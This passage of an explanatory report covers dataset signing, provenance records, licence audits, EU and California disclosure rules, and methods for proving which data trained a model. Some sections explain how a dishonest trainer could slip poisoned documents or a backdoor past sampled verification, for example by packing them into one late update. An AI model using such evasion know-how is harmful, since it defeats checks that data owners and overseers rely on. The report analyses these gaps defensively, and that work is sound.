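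Having people sign for changes would work well for 1,000 guidelines. But in a large web corpus such as Olmo 3's, programs make nearly all the changes, and no person could meaningfully sign for billions of deletions. The nearest equivalent is for each automated job to sign its output under its own identity, which Sigstore allows.

The agencies say to check the database's certificate whenever a training run accesses it. If the check fails, the developer should abort the training and audit the whole database for changes. Sentry's check would come too late to avoid the cost of training.

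They also recommend quantum-resistant signatures. A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate private keys from public keys in the signature schemes most people use today, and then forge signatures. Datasets can stay in use for decades, so their publishers have more reason to prepare than people who need only short-lived signatures. Sigstore originally supported only one scheme, which a quantum computer could break. Trail of Bits, in a post excerpted in Tux Machines' *Security Leftovers* (2026), describes two years of work to let users choose among schemes, including test versions of two quantum-resistant ones, ML-DSA and LMS. HAWK, a candidate for a further US standard, won't be among the choices because its designers withdrew it on 29 July 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). The day before, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an AI-assisted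 attack that halved HAWK's effective key size.

HAWK was not yet in use, and the attack doesn't affect the schemes that are already standards. But publishers should expect to replace a signature scheme at some point. If they do it before the old scheme is broken, they only have to sign the same 32-byte root hash again with a new key.

### Valid signatures on bad data

A thief who has the hospital's private key can sign a poisoned dosage table, and the university's checks will all succeed. Nesbitt describes the same problem at software download sites that sign whatever their users upload, where a release uploaded with stolen credentials gets the same signature as a real one. If the key is long-lived, the thief can also put an old date on a new signature, so users can no longer be sure which older releases are genuine unless there is an independent record of when the hospital signed each one.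 Sigstore's log provides that record, but according to the project's documentation, Sigstore doesn't handle stolen login accounts, and the project recommends two-factor login.

A dataset's signature should be tied to an identity that nobody else can acquire later. A flaw in npm, the main download site for JavaScript software, shows why. npm let publishers authorise releases from a named project on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but it checked the project's name and not its permanent identification number. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that when a publisher renamed or deleted a project, anyone could register the old name and release new versions of the package without stealing anything. Those releases came with a valid signed record of how they were built. npm has since changed its checks.

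Dishonest employees are harder to guard against because they may be allowed to sign. In the podcast, Maruseac mentioned interns who had sabotaged other interns' training runs by tampering with saved copies of the model. If the organisation signs only after the sabotage, it vouches for the damaged version. In its account of model signing, Google says it assumes that the training systems are trustworthy. A public log at least stops an insider from releasing something in the organisation's name without leaving a trace. The hospital can also require signatures from two pharmacists, so that a dishonest one needs an accomplice.

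An honest curator's signature can't reveal that the data were bad before they were signed. Suppose an attacker buys some of the expired domains in an image list and serves poisoned images from them. A curator then downloads the images, hashes them and signs the result. The signature is accurate, but it only lets users detect changes made after signing. Only an earlier signature, such as one from the original photographer, could have helped, and very few web pages or pictures have one.

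Finally, the signer may be a stranger. Anyone with a free email account can get a Sigstore certificate in moments, so users learn very little from a "Signed" badge alone. Maruseac pointed out that several accounts on Hugging Face offer versions of Llama, Meta's language model, and that some belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious copies to prove that a familiar name isn't enough. Signatures would help users tell Meta's files from the copies only if they already knew which identity was Meta's. The university therefore needs to list in advance whose signature it will accept for which dataset. A stranger's signature can at least show that this month's release comes from the same source as last month's.

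### Does signing certify the wrong thing?

These cases all support an objection to signing datasets at all. Users want to know whether the data are accurate and safe, which a signature can't show, and the word "Signed" may lead people to trust the data more than they should. For text from the web, most of the danger arises before anyone signs the dataset.

The agencies try to close this gap by asking curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it. They also suggest that users require a formal certificate that the dataset contains no *known* compromised data. Clinicians could honestly certify 1,000 guidelines after reading them, but nobody could do the same for a web crawl, where "to the best of our ability" would mean that some filters had run. The weaker certificate is realistic, but it covers only problems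 that somebody has already discovered.

Defenders of signing can answer that it makes blame and recall possible, even if it can't prevent the harm. In December 2024, attackers broke into the release process of Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software. According to Nesbitt, the first malicious releases came with valid signed build records, so the records didn't protect anyone who downloaded those releases. A later batch, which the attackers uploaded with a leaked access token, had no such records. This difference let investigators tell which releases came through the hijacked process and which through the token, and so what needed repair.

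Recall works similarly. If developers sign both their datasets and statements of which datasets went into which models, a program can list every model that needs retraining because of a bad dataset. Maruseac wants to do this with GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that maps how software components depend on each other. This is still a goal, because few developers produce such statements. A simpler form is already practical. The hospital can sign its revocation list so that other organisations' software can safely act on it automatically.

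Signatures work well for publishers who can be found and have a reputation to lose, such as a hospital, a medical society or a large company. They work much less well for the open web, where a curator would take the blame for a poisoned page they had never read while its writer stayed anonymous. The operators of the Pravda network would leave their articles unsigned, because developers could use truthful signatures to filter them out. A developer who responded by rejecting all unsigned pages would lose almost the entire web.

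## Provenance records: where the data came from

Developers who train on unsigned pages can still record where each page came from and what happened to it afterwards. A graph is the most precise way to do this, because a dataset usually has several sources, each with its own history.

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, builds such graphs from entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities, as when a program filters a file. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened. If a hospital's data team cleans up posts from a forum, the graph might contain these lines:

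```
used(clean-up, forum-raw)
wasGeneratedBy(forum-clean, clean-up)
wasDerivedFrom(forum-clean, forum-raw)
wasAssociatedWith(clean-up, data-team)
```

The third line is needed because an activity can use something that never affects its output. In the standard's example, a painter mixes some paint but doesn't apply it, so the painting does not derive from that paint. W3C leaves it to users to decide when one entity derives from another, and this can be difficult with datasets. A program that removes near-duplicates reads every document, and the ones it discards help determine which ones stay. A copyright holder whose page was discarded would probably not count it as a source, but someone investigating an attack might, because an attacker's page could have caused the program to discard a correct one.

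Provenance records show where data came from, while documentation describes what a dataset contains and what it is for. For example, documentation might state that a file holds 9,400 questions and answers in English. Anyone can confirm that by opening the file, but they still won't know who wrote the answers. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) points out that good documentation supports accountability but doesn't by itself let anyone trace a change to the contribution behind it.

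Provenance also differs from integrity, since a file can be unchanged and still have an unknown origin. Including each file's hash in the provenance record ties its history to the file's exact bytes.

### A fine-tuning set with three sources

Suppose the hospital wants to fine-tune a chatbot on questions and answers. It licenses 4,000 pairs from a medical publisher, scrapes 6,000 threads from a nurses' forum and keeps 3,000 of them, and has a commercial language model write three pairs from each of the hospital's 1,000 guidelines. That makes 10,000 records, and removing duplicates leaves 9,400.

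| Step | What the record should include |
|---|---|
| Receive the licensed archive | The contract, its end date and permitted uses; the edition; a hash of the delivered files |
| Scrape the forum | The address, time and hash of each stored page; the crawler's version; the site's terms on that day |
| Filter the threads | The program's version and settings; which threads it removed; who approved the settings |
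| Generate new pairs | The hash of the guideline behind each pair; the exact prompt; the model's version and settings; the provider's terms |
| Mix and remove duplicates | The hash of each input set; the rule for choosing a copy; every source of each surviving record |
| Release the dataset | The root hash and version; who approved the release; any exceptions they granted |

This adds detail to the minimum that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets for the much larger datasets behind general-purpose models. The paper also recommends that developers log waivers for particular sources. These waivers are worth keeping because they show where somebody knew of a problem and used the source anyway.

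With a provenance record, the hospital can find the data it has to delete if the publisher's contract ends. If a forum account turns out to belong to an attacker, staff can remove that account's posts and keep the rest. Without the record, they would have to throw away the whole dataset or search it by hand.

Storing this information is practical even for a large corpus. At 200 bytes per document, the history of the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's training mix would take up 630 gigabytes, about a fortieth of the size of the training text. Getting every program in the pipeline to pass the information on is harder.

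### What the main formats hold

Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, are written answers to standard questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. They suit one carefully made dataset, but a developer who combines hundreds of datasets can't easily merge their written answers.

Two machine-readable formats grew out of the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how volunteers added 36 fields for AI models and datasets to one of them, SPDX. The dataset fields cover how the data were collected and processed, known biases, and whether the data include sensitive personal information. SPDX's *Dataset* requires a valid record to give exactly one declared licence, which the dataset's makers state, and one concluded licence,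 which the record's writer believes applies. For the hospital's mixture, a single concluded licence would have to combine a contract, a forum's terms and a model provider's terms. SPDX also accepts "no assertion", so a record can be valid when nobody knows the licence.

The other format, CycloneDX, is better suited to tracing ancestry. In CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, an example entry for a text-to-speech model points to the model's training data and, under "pedigree", names the earlier model it was built on. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.DataGovernance* shows that the format also has fields for a dataset's owners, stewards and custodians, so users know whom to ask.

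Large companies wrote another standard for the data they exchange. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 19 members of the Data & Trust Alliance, including Mastercard, Pfizer and Walmart, drafted the first version, published in July 2024. It covers a dataset's source, provenance and permitted uses. The standards body OASIS then took over the work. Six of the eight voting members of its committee approved a new draft in May 2026, and OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened it to public comment until 12 June. The committee wants labels that can apply to a whole database, a table or a single column (OASIS's *Call for Participation*). Such labels make sense for a company's customer records, but the answer column in the hospital's dataset would mix all three sources, so each row would need its own label.

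Governments have begun to recommend bills of materials for AI too. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes guidance with seven groups of entries, including one for datasets, and notes that following the guidance could help companies meet some of their duties under EU law.

In all of these formats, a statement that anyone can verify may sit beside one that readers have to take on trust:

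| Field | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|
| Hash, size, number of records | Compute it from the data |
| Language, overlap with a known dataset | Estimate it from the data |
| Publisher | Check a signature, if there is one |
| Licence | Compare it with the creator's own statement |
| Address and date of a web page | Look for a copy in an independent archive |
| Filter and settings | Run the filter again on the stored input |
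| "Contains no personal data" | Search for a counterexample; finding none proves little |
| Author, consent, intended use | Usually impossible from the data |

Most of the checkable fields describe the dataset's present state. Checking fields about its past usually requires outside evidence, some of which disappears when a website closes or a company deletes its logs.

### Missing and mistaken licences

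Licences are a good test of dataset records because an auditor can compare the label on a hosting site with what the creator wrote. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, did this for 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular fine-tuning collections. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *The Data Provenance Initiative*. Annotators gathered the licences listed on several sites, then looked for one that the creators had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

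Hugging Face listed no licence for 69% of the datasets, and GitHub listed none for 72%. The annotators found licences for all but about 31%, so most of the missing licences existed but weren't listed on the site. They also judged Hugging Face's labels too permissive for 27% of the datasets and GitHub's for 29%, often because someone had mistaken the code's licence for the data's.

The published counts imply that the 27% includes 217 datasets for which Hugging Face had no label, and 164 that it labelled as commercially usable although the annotators found no licence. The more serious error, a commercial label on a dataset that the annotators classed as non-commercial or academic-only, affected 122 datasets, or 6.6%. That count depends on a disputed decision by Mahari and colleagues to treat OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial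 licence. People who got the text from someone else may not be bound by those terms.

The group's next audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), examined the sources of 3,916 datasets (3,717 text, 95 speech and 104 video) from 659 organisations. It compared each dataset's licence with the terms of the websites or models that supplied its content. Non-commercial licences covered 21% of the text, measured in tokens, but 99.8% of it came from datasets with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source. Measured in hours, the corresponding figures were 26% and 78% for speech, and 33% and 99% for video.

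These figures probably overstate how much of the content is restricted, since the auditors seem to have counted a whole dataset as restricted if any one of its sources was. Even so, a dataset's own licence reveals little about its origins, and a developer who checked only that licence would miss most of the restrictions the auditors found.

A newer audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application on Hugging Face and GitHub. It then examined the chains in which all three were labelled with permissive licences, which allow almost any use if people keep the licence text and copyright notice. Of the 1,015 datasets in these chains, 96.5% lacked the full licence text, and 2.3% had both the text and a notice. Among the models trained on datasets with both, 27.59% kept the notice.

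The last figure rests on only about 23 datasets, so it could easily be quite different in another sample. A missing licence text is a less serious fault than a false label, since most developers know what "MIT" permits, though Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse without the text may fall outside the licence. Their count of models with known training data may matter more for provenance. They began with 152,246 models, mostly ones that at least one user had "liked", and could link only 39,942 (about 26%) to any named training dataset, even after checking the models they were built on.

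### Datasets made from other datasets

Even when developers name a dataset, they may not know what went into it. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) traced 83 popular fine-tuning datasets back to the datasets they were built from. AI agents read the papers, web pages and code repositories about each dataset, extracted its sources, and then did the same for those sources. People reviewed the links the agents were least confident about. The resulting graph has 430 datasets and 971 links.

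The graph showed duplication that the datasets' makers apparently hadn't noticed. Fast-Math-R1-SFT combined one dataset with a larger one that already contained it, and 5.30% of its records were redundant. In open-instruct-v1, 46.48% were redundant. A developer who trains on open-instruct-v1 uses nearly half the training effort on repeats, and any poisoned record among them gets extra weight.

Test questions had spread in the same way. A dataset called Caco-1.3M contained 37.95% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics test. Its makers had added them indirectly, by using other datasets that contained them. A model trained on Caco-1.3M could therefore get a high score on Omni-Math partly by remembering answers. Poisoned records could also spread between datasets like this, though the researchers didn't look for any.

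The method depends on what dataset makers chose to write down. The agents are unlikely to find a source that the makers left out, and they can also invent one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) recommends caution with any provenance that a model has inferred, because of the risk of hallucination and confirmation bias. The overlap figures are more reliable than the graph because the researchers confirmed them by comparing records. A developer without written histories can best use such a graph as a list of places to check.

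### The first statement

*Tracing the Roots* found no ancestors in its graph for 68% of the general-purpose datasets. Some were original work, some dated from before 2020, the search's cutoff, and others may have had incomplete documentation.

Every provenance record ultimately depends on a statement that no earlier record supports, even if it reaches the data's true origin. Suppose the hospital traces an answer to a post by a forum user called "nightshift_rn". The forum's logs can confirm when the account posted it, but not that a nurse owns the account, or that the nurse wrote the answer instead of pasting it from a chatbot. The forum could check its members against the nursing register, but then the hospital would have to trust both the forum's check and the register.

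The W3C PROV standard lets users record the provenance of a provenance record, including who wrote it and when. This helps people choose between conflicting accounts of the same file. But people can also question the added information, and signing a record only establishes who made it. Mistakes also accumulate in long chains. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being recorded correctly, and the errors are independent, the whole chain has about a 77% chance of being right.

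In practice, people stop tracing the data's origin at a point where lying would be difficult or expensive. An independent archive can make lying difficult. If Common Crawl stored the nurse's answer in 2018, nobody can have generated it with a modern chatbot, and an attacker would have had to plan years ahead. In a contract, the medical publisher can promise that qualified people wrote its answers and accept liability if they didn't, which makes lying expensive. The hospital still hasn't verified who wrote the answers, but it knows who will pay if the promise is false.

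A determined attacker will lie in a provenance record, but the record, like a signature, still helps with recalling bad data. Once the hospital learns that "nightshift_rn" was a fraud, it can find every record that depends on that account, including answers that another program translated or rewrote.

### One record with many parents

Translation is the simplest of these cases. Suppose a program translates a Spanish post for the hospital's dataset and turns "0,5 mg" into "5 mg". A hash check can't catch this error, but if the record contains the original post's hash and the program's version, a Spanish speaker can find the post and compare the dose. The program is the translation's second parent, and a fault in it could affect every other post it translated.

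Removing duplicates is harder to record, because one remaining document can have several sources. After the exact-match step in *Olmo 3*, each remaining document represented about three copies on average, so a developer who records only the address of the copy that was kept loses about two thirds of the addresses. In the hospital's dataset, a forum user may have copied an answer from the publisher's archive. If the program keeps only the forum copy and its address, nobody will delete the answer when the publisher's contract ends. Keeping only the publisher's copy and address means that a search for the forum user's posts will miss the answer if that user turns out to be an attacker, although in that case the answer should probably stay. The safest approach is to keep every address and let people decide which ones matter.

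Synthetic data, which models generate, has the most parent sources. It is also becoming common. Longpre and colleagues found that synthetic text in the fine-tuning datasets they studied rose from less than 0.1% of the amount of text from online encyclopaedias in 2020 to 10% in 2024.

Each of the hospital's 3,000 generated pairs has a guideline, a prompt and a model as its direct parents. The model was trained on perhaps billions of web pages. A useful record lists the direct parents exactly and links to the model's own record. Listing every web page as an ancestor of every answer might be correct, but it wouldn't help anyone find a fault. If one guideline is wrong, the hospital can withdraw the three pairs made from it, but if the model was poisoned, all 3,000 are suspect.

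This only works if people record which model they used. Among the synthetic datasets in the 2024 audit, the most common entry for the generating model was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15.0%. OpenAI has changed the models behind ChatGPT many times, so users of those datasets couldn't tell whether a later warning about one of the models applied to their data. Even when the exact version is given, the linked record for a commercial model usually contains little more than the law requires its developer to publish.

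### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) supplies the standard form. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template*, providers must put the summary on their website and wherever they distribute the model by the time the model goes on the EU market. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027.

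The form requires less detail about licensed data than about some other sources. Readers would therefore learn more about the forum scrape than about the publisher's archive in a mixture like the hospital's. This protects commercial contracts and may do little harm to security, since a publisher under contract is easier to hold responsible than a stranger on a forum.

Another part of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in some medical devices. Their providers must manage how they collect and prepare data, know where it came from, look for biases, and make the datasets as complete and free of errors as possible. The resulting documents are closer to the full record in the table above than a public summary is, but they are mainly for regulators. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built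 into regulated products.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a "high-level" summary of their training data. The items listed in ConductAtlas' *California AB 2013 AI Training Data Transparency* include the data's sources, the number of data points, the period they cover, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the law is meant to help consumers compare AI systems and decide how far to trust them.

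Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Generative AI Developers Show Their Data* (2025) explains that the law covers anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative system for public use in California, which can include a company that only fine-tunes somebody else's model. A Californian hospital might therefore have to publish a summary for a fine-tuned chatbot it offers to patients, but probably not for one meant for its own staff. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism of its own and no provision on protecting trade secrets.

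### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic met the deadline for publishing training data disclosures under California's AB 2013, and other companies will probably copy their documents, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes both disclosures as broad and general, with no details about particular datasets.

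xAI sued to stop the law, arguing among other things that its key terms were too vague and that it would expose trade secrets. A federal judge declined to block enforcement, according to AI CERTs' *California's Data Transparency Law*. Commentators at the Institute for Law & AI, cited in *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had complied without disclosing anything sensitive. That weakens xAI's trade-secret argument, but it also suggests that a company can disclose very little and still claim to have complied.

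In Europe, many developers were slow to publish anything. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found only five summaries of training content published under the AI Act by 12 January 2026. By August, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin had found 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). It graded 38 of them using its own scoring system, mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab estimated that another 20 were missing. OpenAI, for example, published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might be allowed if Sol is a version of Luna.

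Many of the lab's complaints are easier to verify than its grades. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident. Google covered whole families of models in one document, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that showed differences between related models. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether it did. The lab found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax.

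No provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the form has a place for them. Companies facing copyright lawsuits have an obvious reason to keep such a list short. Most providers also named Common Crawl as a source without saying which of its archives they used. Each archive has a fixed name and a public index, so one extra line in the summary would let the clinic from the start of this account look up whether its page on wound care was available for training. That line would also let a security researcher check whether a crawler visited a site before or after its domain name changed hands.

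## Proving which data a model was trained on

Even a summary that named every crawl archive would still be the developer's own account of the training. Suppose a company sells the hospital a chatbot and says that it fine-tuned an open model on version 5.1 of the hospital's guidelines and nothing else. The hospital signed the guidelines and the company signed the model, so anyone can check that both are genuine. But both signatures would still be valid if the company had used the 2012 edition, added some forum posts or skipped the fine-tuning, because they cover only the files, not the training run.

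The company can support its statement with a signed claim about the training run, a report from secure hardware, a record that lets someone replay parts of the run, or a mathematical proof. The cost rises steeply from the first option to the last.

### Signed claims

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers sign a set of training claims for each model. The claims cover the datasets and their hashes, the rule for sampling records, the training code, the software environment, the settings and the hardware. The signed statement identifies the model by its hash, so nobody can attach one model's claims to another. Before the model enters a hospital's systems, a program called a promotion gate checks the claims and then admits, quarantines or blocks the model.

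This takes little more work than hashing the files, so it is practical for a model of any size. Tan and colleagues present a design and a plan for testing it, but no measurements yet. They don't assume signed claims will always be available or reliable. If the evidence is missing, the gate scans the files for malicious code and quarantines the model.

The hospital still has to trust whoever signed the claim, because a company can include the guidelines' hash without ever having opened them. It helps if the cloud service that ran the training signs the claim automatically, since the company would then have to deceive the service or get its help to make a false claim. But the service might only detect that the training program opened the guidelines, which the program could do without training on them.

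### Secure hardware

Some processors can sign evidence of which program they are running. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key. When a program starts in the chip's protected area, known as an enclave or trusted execution environment, the chip hashes the program and signs the hash. If the program also hashes the dataset it reads and the model it writes, the chip's signature can cover all three hashes. The hospital checks that signature with the manufacturer's help, then compares the program's hash with the hash of training code that somebody has inspected.

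*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) calls this approach fast but notes that users must trust the chip's maker and the enclave's software. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) adds that enclaves are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. The company usually has the machine in its own building, so it can spend as long as it likes on such an attack. If it obtained a single chip's signing key, it could sign reports about runs that never took place.

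*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports that using an enclave added only 3–6% to the training time. But the enclave ran just the program that chose the records and enforced the settings. The main calculations ran outside it, and the design relies on a separate mathematical proof for them. Protecting the whole run with enclaves would probably add more overhead, and it would need GPUs with the same security features.

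Even an unbreakable enclave reports only which program ran. If the training code can read from a second data source that it doesn't hash, the report will be accurate but incomplete, so someone has to check the code for such sources.

### Replaying a sample of the run

A user who had the data and the code could repeat the training and compare the results, but that takes as much compute as the original run, so researchers have looked for less demanding tests. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights.

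In one approach, the trainer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the records. Otherwise a dishonest trainer could try many seeds and pick one that made a false account fit. The verifier can then check copies of the model saved during training. A model briefly fits the records it has just seen unusually well, so the copies should show this effect for the records that the trainer claims to have just used.

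This method catches a trainer who lists data it didn't use. It works much less well against secret additions, because the declared records still have their usual effect on the model. When Liu and Sharma (2026) compared it with their own method in *Training Witnesses*, it couldn't reliably detect added data.

Their system keeps a signed record of every update, or training step. For each update, a checking program on the trainer's computer does the following:

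1. It records a hash of the batch and fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's state. (The optimiser's state is a set of running totals that training carries from one update to the next.)
2. It lets the trainer perform the update, then records the new fingerprints.
3. It calculates a random number from the record to decide whether to check this update. In the tests, it checked 1% of them.
4. If it checks the update, it repeats the calculation with the declared data and compares the results.

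The trainer has to commit to each result before learning whether the program will check it. Each record also includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or insert an update later without detection.

Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, which they trained on two GPUs, the method added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. A user can check the certificate on one CPU core, without the training data.

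If the trainer used undeclared data in k updates, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^k

That is 1% for one update, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. Training a model like Olmo 3 takes roughly 740,000 updates, so 300 is about 0.04% of the run. This works well against a trainer who adds a lot of data.

The system is much weaker against a few poisoned documents. If a trainer spread 250 of them over 250 updates, the system would catch the trainer about 92% of the time. But at the average length of Olmo 3's web documents, all 250 would fit in less than a twentieth of one update, and a trainer who put them all in the same update would have a 99% chance of escaping detection. Liu and Sharma spread their test attacks evenly over the run, so their results don't show whether a backdoor planted in one update would survive the rest of the training. The trainer could make survival more likely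 by choosing one of the last updates.

They also argue that a cheating trainer would need about 100 complete runs to get one past the checks. By their formula, this holds only if the trainer falsifies about 460 updates in each run. With one false update per run, 99 runs out of 100 would pass.

A trainer could also alter the weights directly. The fingerprint keeps only part of the information in each table of weights, so different weights can have the same fingerprint. When the program repeats an update, it compares the fingerprints and the full optimiser state, but it compares only one weight exactly. The mathematical guarantee against a small alteration that preserves the fingerprint is therefore very weak. In experiments, however, Liu and Sharma tried to change a 100-million-weight model's behaviour without disturbing its fingerprint, and the fingerprint exposed every attempt they plotted.

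The biggest assumption is that the trainer can't tamper with a program on its own computer. The program's code is scrambled to make tampering difficult. Liu and Sharma asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to forge a certificate, and it hadn't succeeded after eight hours. That is weak evidence about what a company could do with a team of specialists and several months. They acknowledge that they haven't had a full security audit. They also describe a version that replaces the scrambled program with cryptographic proofs, but it would be slower.

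### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. The hospital has to trust only the cryptography and the software that implements it, not a chip or a scrambled program.

The company, acting as the prover, first commits to the dataset and the starting weights, then writes each update as a long list of equations. Most of the computation in an update is matrix multiplication, which consists of very large sums. Xia and colleagues explain how a protocol called sumcheck tests such a sum. A sum of 2^30 terms, or about a billion, takes 30 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, the prover answers with a short formula, and the remaining problem is halved. A prover who started with a false total would almost certainly fail the check.

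*zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. According to Liu and Sharma, proving each update took less than a second for a network of 10 million weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) worked on language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, but only for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at 122 to 249 seconds per update on one data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the update itself.

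In the VeriLoRA paper's own measurements, checking a proof took 14–31% as long as producing it. Someone with the data and weights could repeat the update more than 100 times before the check finished. Proving each update this way makes sense only if the company needs to keep the data or weights secret.

Memory is another obstacle, because the proof has to cover every intermediate value. For one LoRA update to a 7-billion-weight model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The proving work fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software processes one layer at a time.

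*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* combines the proofs so that checking them takes much less computation. Before training, the company publishes the Merkle root of the dataset and hashes of the starting model and the settings. The proof for each update shows that the batch came from that dataset and that the company followed the declared method. The software merges these proofs into one file of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in about 0.2 seconds.

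Producing the proofs took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds per update, depending on the size of the LoRA matrices. At 16.8 seconds each, 10,000 updates run one after another would take about 47 hours. These times are hard to compare with VeriLoRA's because, as Xia and colleagues note, the VeriLoRA paper doesn't report the model's size. The system can also enforce limits without revealing the records, for example that no more than 5% of the records in each pass were medical.

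A company using this system couldn't secretly add records during the run, but it could commit to a dataset that was already poisoned. The hospital should therefore insist that the Merkle root in the proof is the one it signed. The proof also allows small rounding errors because it uses simplified arithmetic, and a wide allowance would let a dishonest trainer adjust the weights somewhat.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs generally reveal the training procedure, since the verifier needs to know which calculation the proof is about. Companies often treat that procedure as a trade secret.

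### A proof that leaves out the training

ZKPROV is designed to avoid the computation needed to prove every update. An authority, such as the hospital, signs a description of its dataset that includes the root hash. The company fine-tunes a model and calculates how much each weight changed. It then combines these changes with a list of test numbers, which it derives from random values attached to the signed description. Finally, it proves that the signature is valid and that it did this arithmetic correctly.

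However, the company can do the arithmetic correctly for any weight changes. Suppose fine-tuning on the guidelines would change three weights by (3, −1, 2), and the test numbers are (5, 4, 1). The combined value is 3×5 − 1×4 + 2×1 = 13. If the company trains on forum posts instead, and the weights change by (1, 1, 1), the value is 10. The company can commit to 10 and prove that it is correct for those changes. None of the equations involves the text of the guidelines or the training calculation.

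Namazi and colleagues say their system prevents a company from claiming to have used an authorised dataset while using another. But their formal definition of cheating covers only a company that uses a description the authority never signed. The authority hands over the signed description before training starts, so a company could avoid cheating under that definition without ever using the data. The system also ties the proof to the chatbot's response, but doesn't prove that the model produced that response.

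The speed is therefore less impressive than it looks. For a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on 800 biomedical questions, the paper reports that producing a proof on a laptop takes 0.8 to 1.5 seconds and checking it takes 0.4 to 1.1 seconds. A comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds to produce a proof. The paper also lists the same three timings twice, once for 8, 16 and 32 layers and once for one, two and three datasets, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

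### Showing that data were not used

The hospital may care more about what the company left out, such as the 2001 report that recommended beta-blockers. Showing that a document was left out requires the company to account for every update, since the document could have entered at any of them, whereas showing that it was used takes evidence about only one.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cites research showing that testing a finished large model with membership inference can neither reliably confirm nor rule out that it learned from a particular record. The company that trained the model needs a complete account of the training run, which anyone can then search for that record.

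A company can use a Merkle tree to show a hospital that a report isn't in its training dataset without publishing the dataset, as long as the company sorts the records by hash. Suppose the sorted hashes are 12, 31, 47 and 80, and the report's hash is 40. The company gives inclusion proofs for 31 and 47, which also show that the two are adjacent. If the whole tree is in order, 40 can't be in it. The hospital needs separate assurance of that order, which a zero-knowledge proof could provide.

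But this search finds only exact copies of the report. Liu and Sharma get around this by recording a value for every sequence of L tokens in the training data, so a search can find a copied passage inside a longer document. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the tokens, as numbers, the value for the sequence starting at position r is

F_r = d_r·a^(L−1) + d_(r+1)·a^(L−2) + … + d_(r+L−1) (mod p)

where a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. The search would still miss a translation or a paraphrase, or a copy with at least one changed token in every sequence of L. It would also miss the report's advice if another model had read the report and written some of the training data.

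These searchable values may reveal more than the trainer intends. Neighbouring sequences share all but two of their tokens, so most terms cancel:

F_(r+1) − a·F_r = d_(r+L) − a^L·d_r (mod p)

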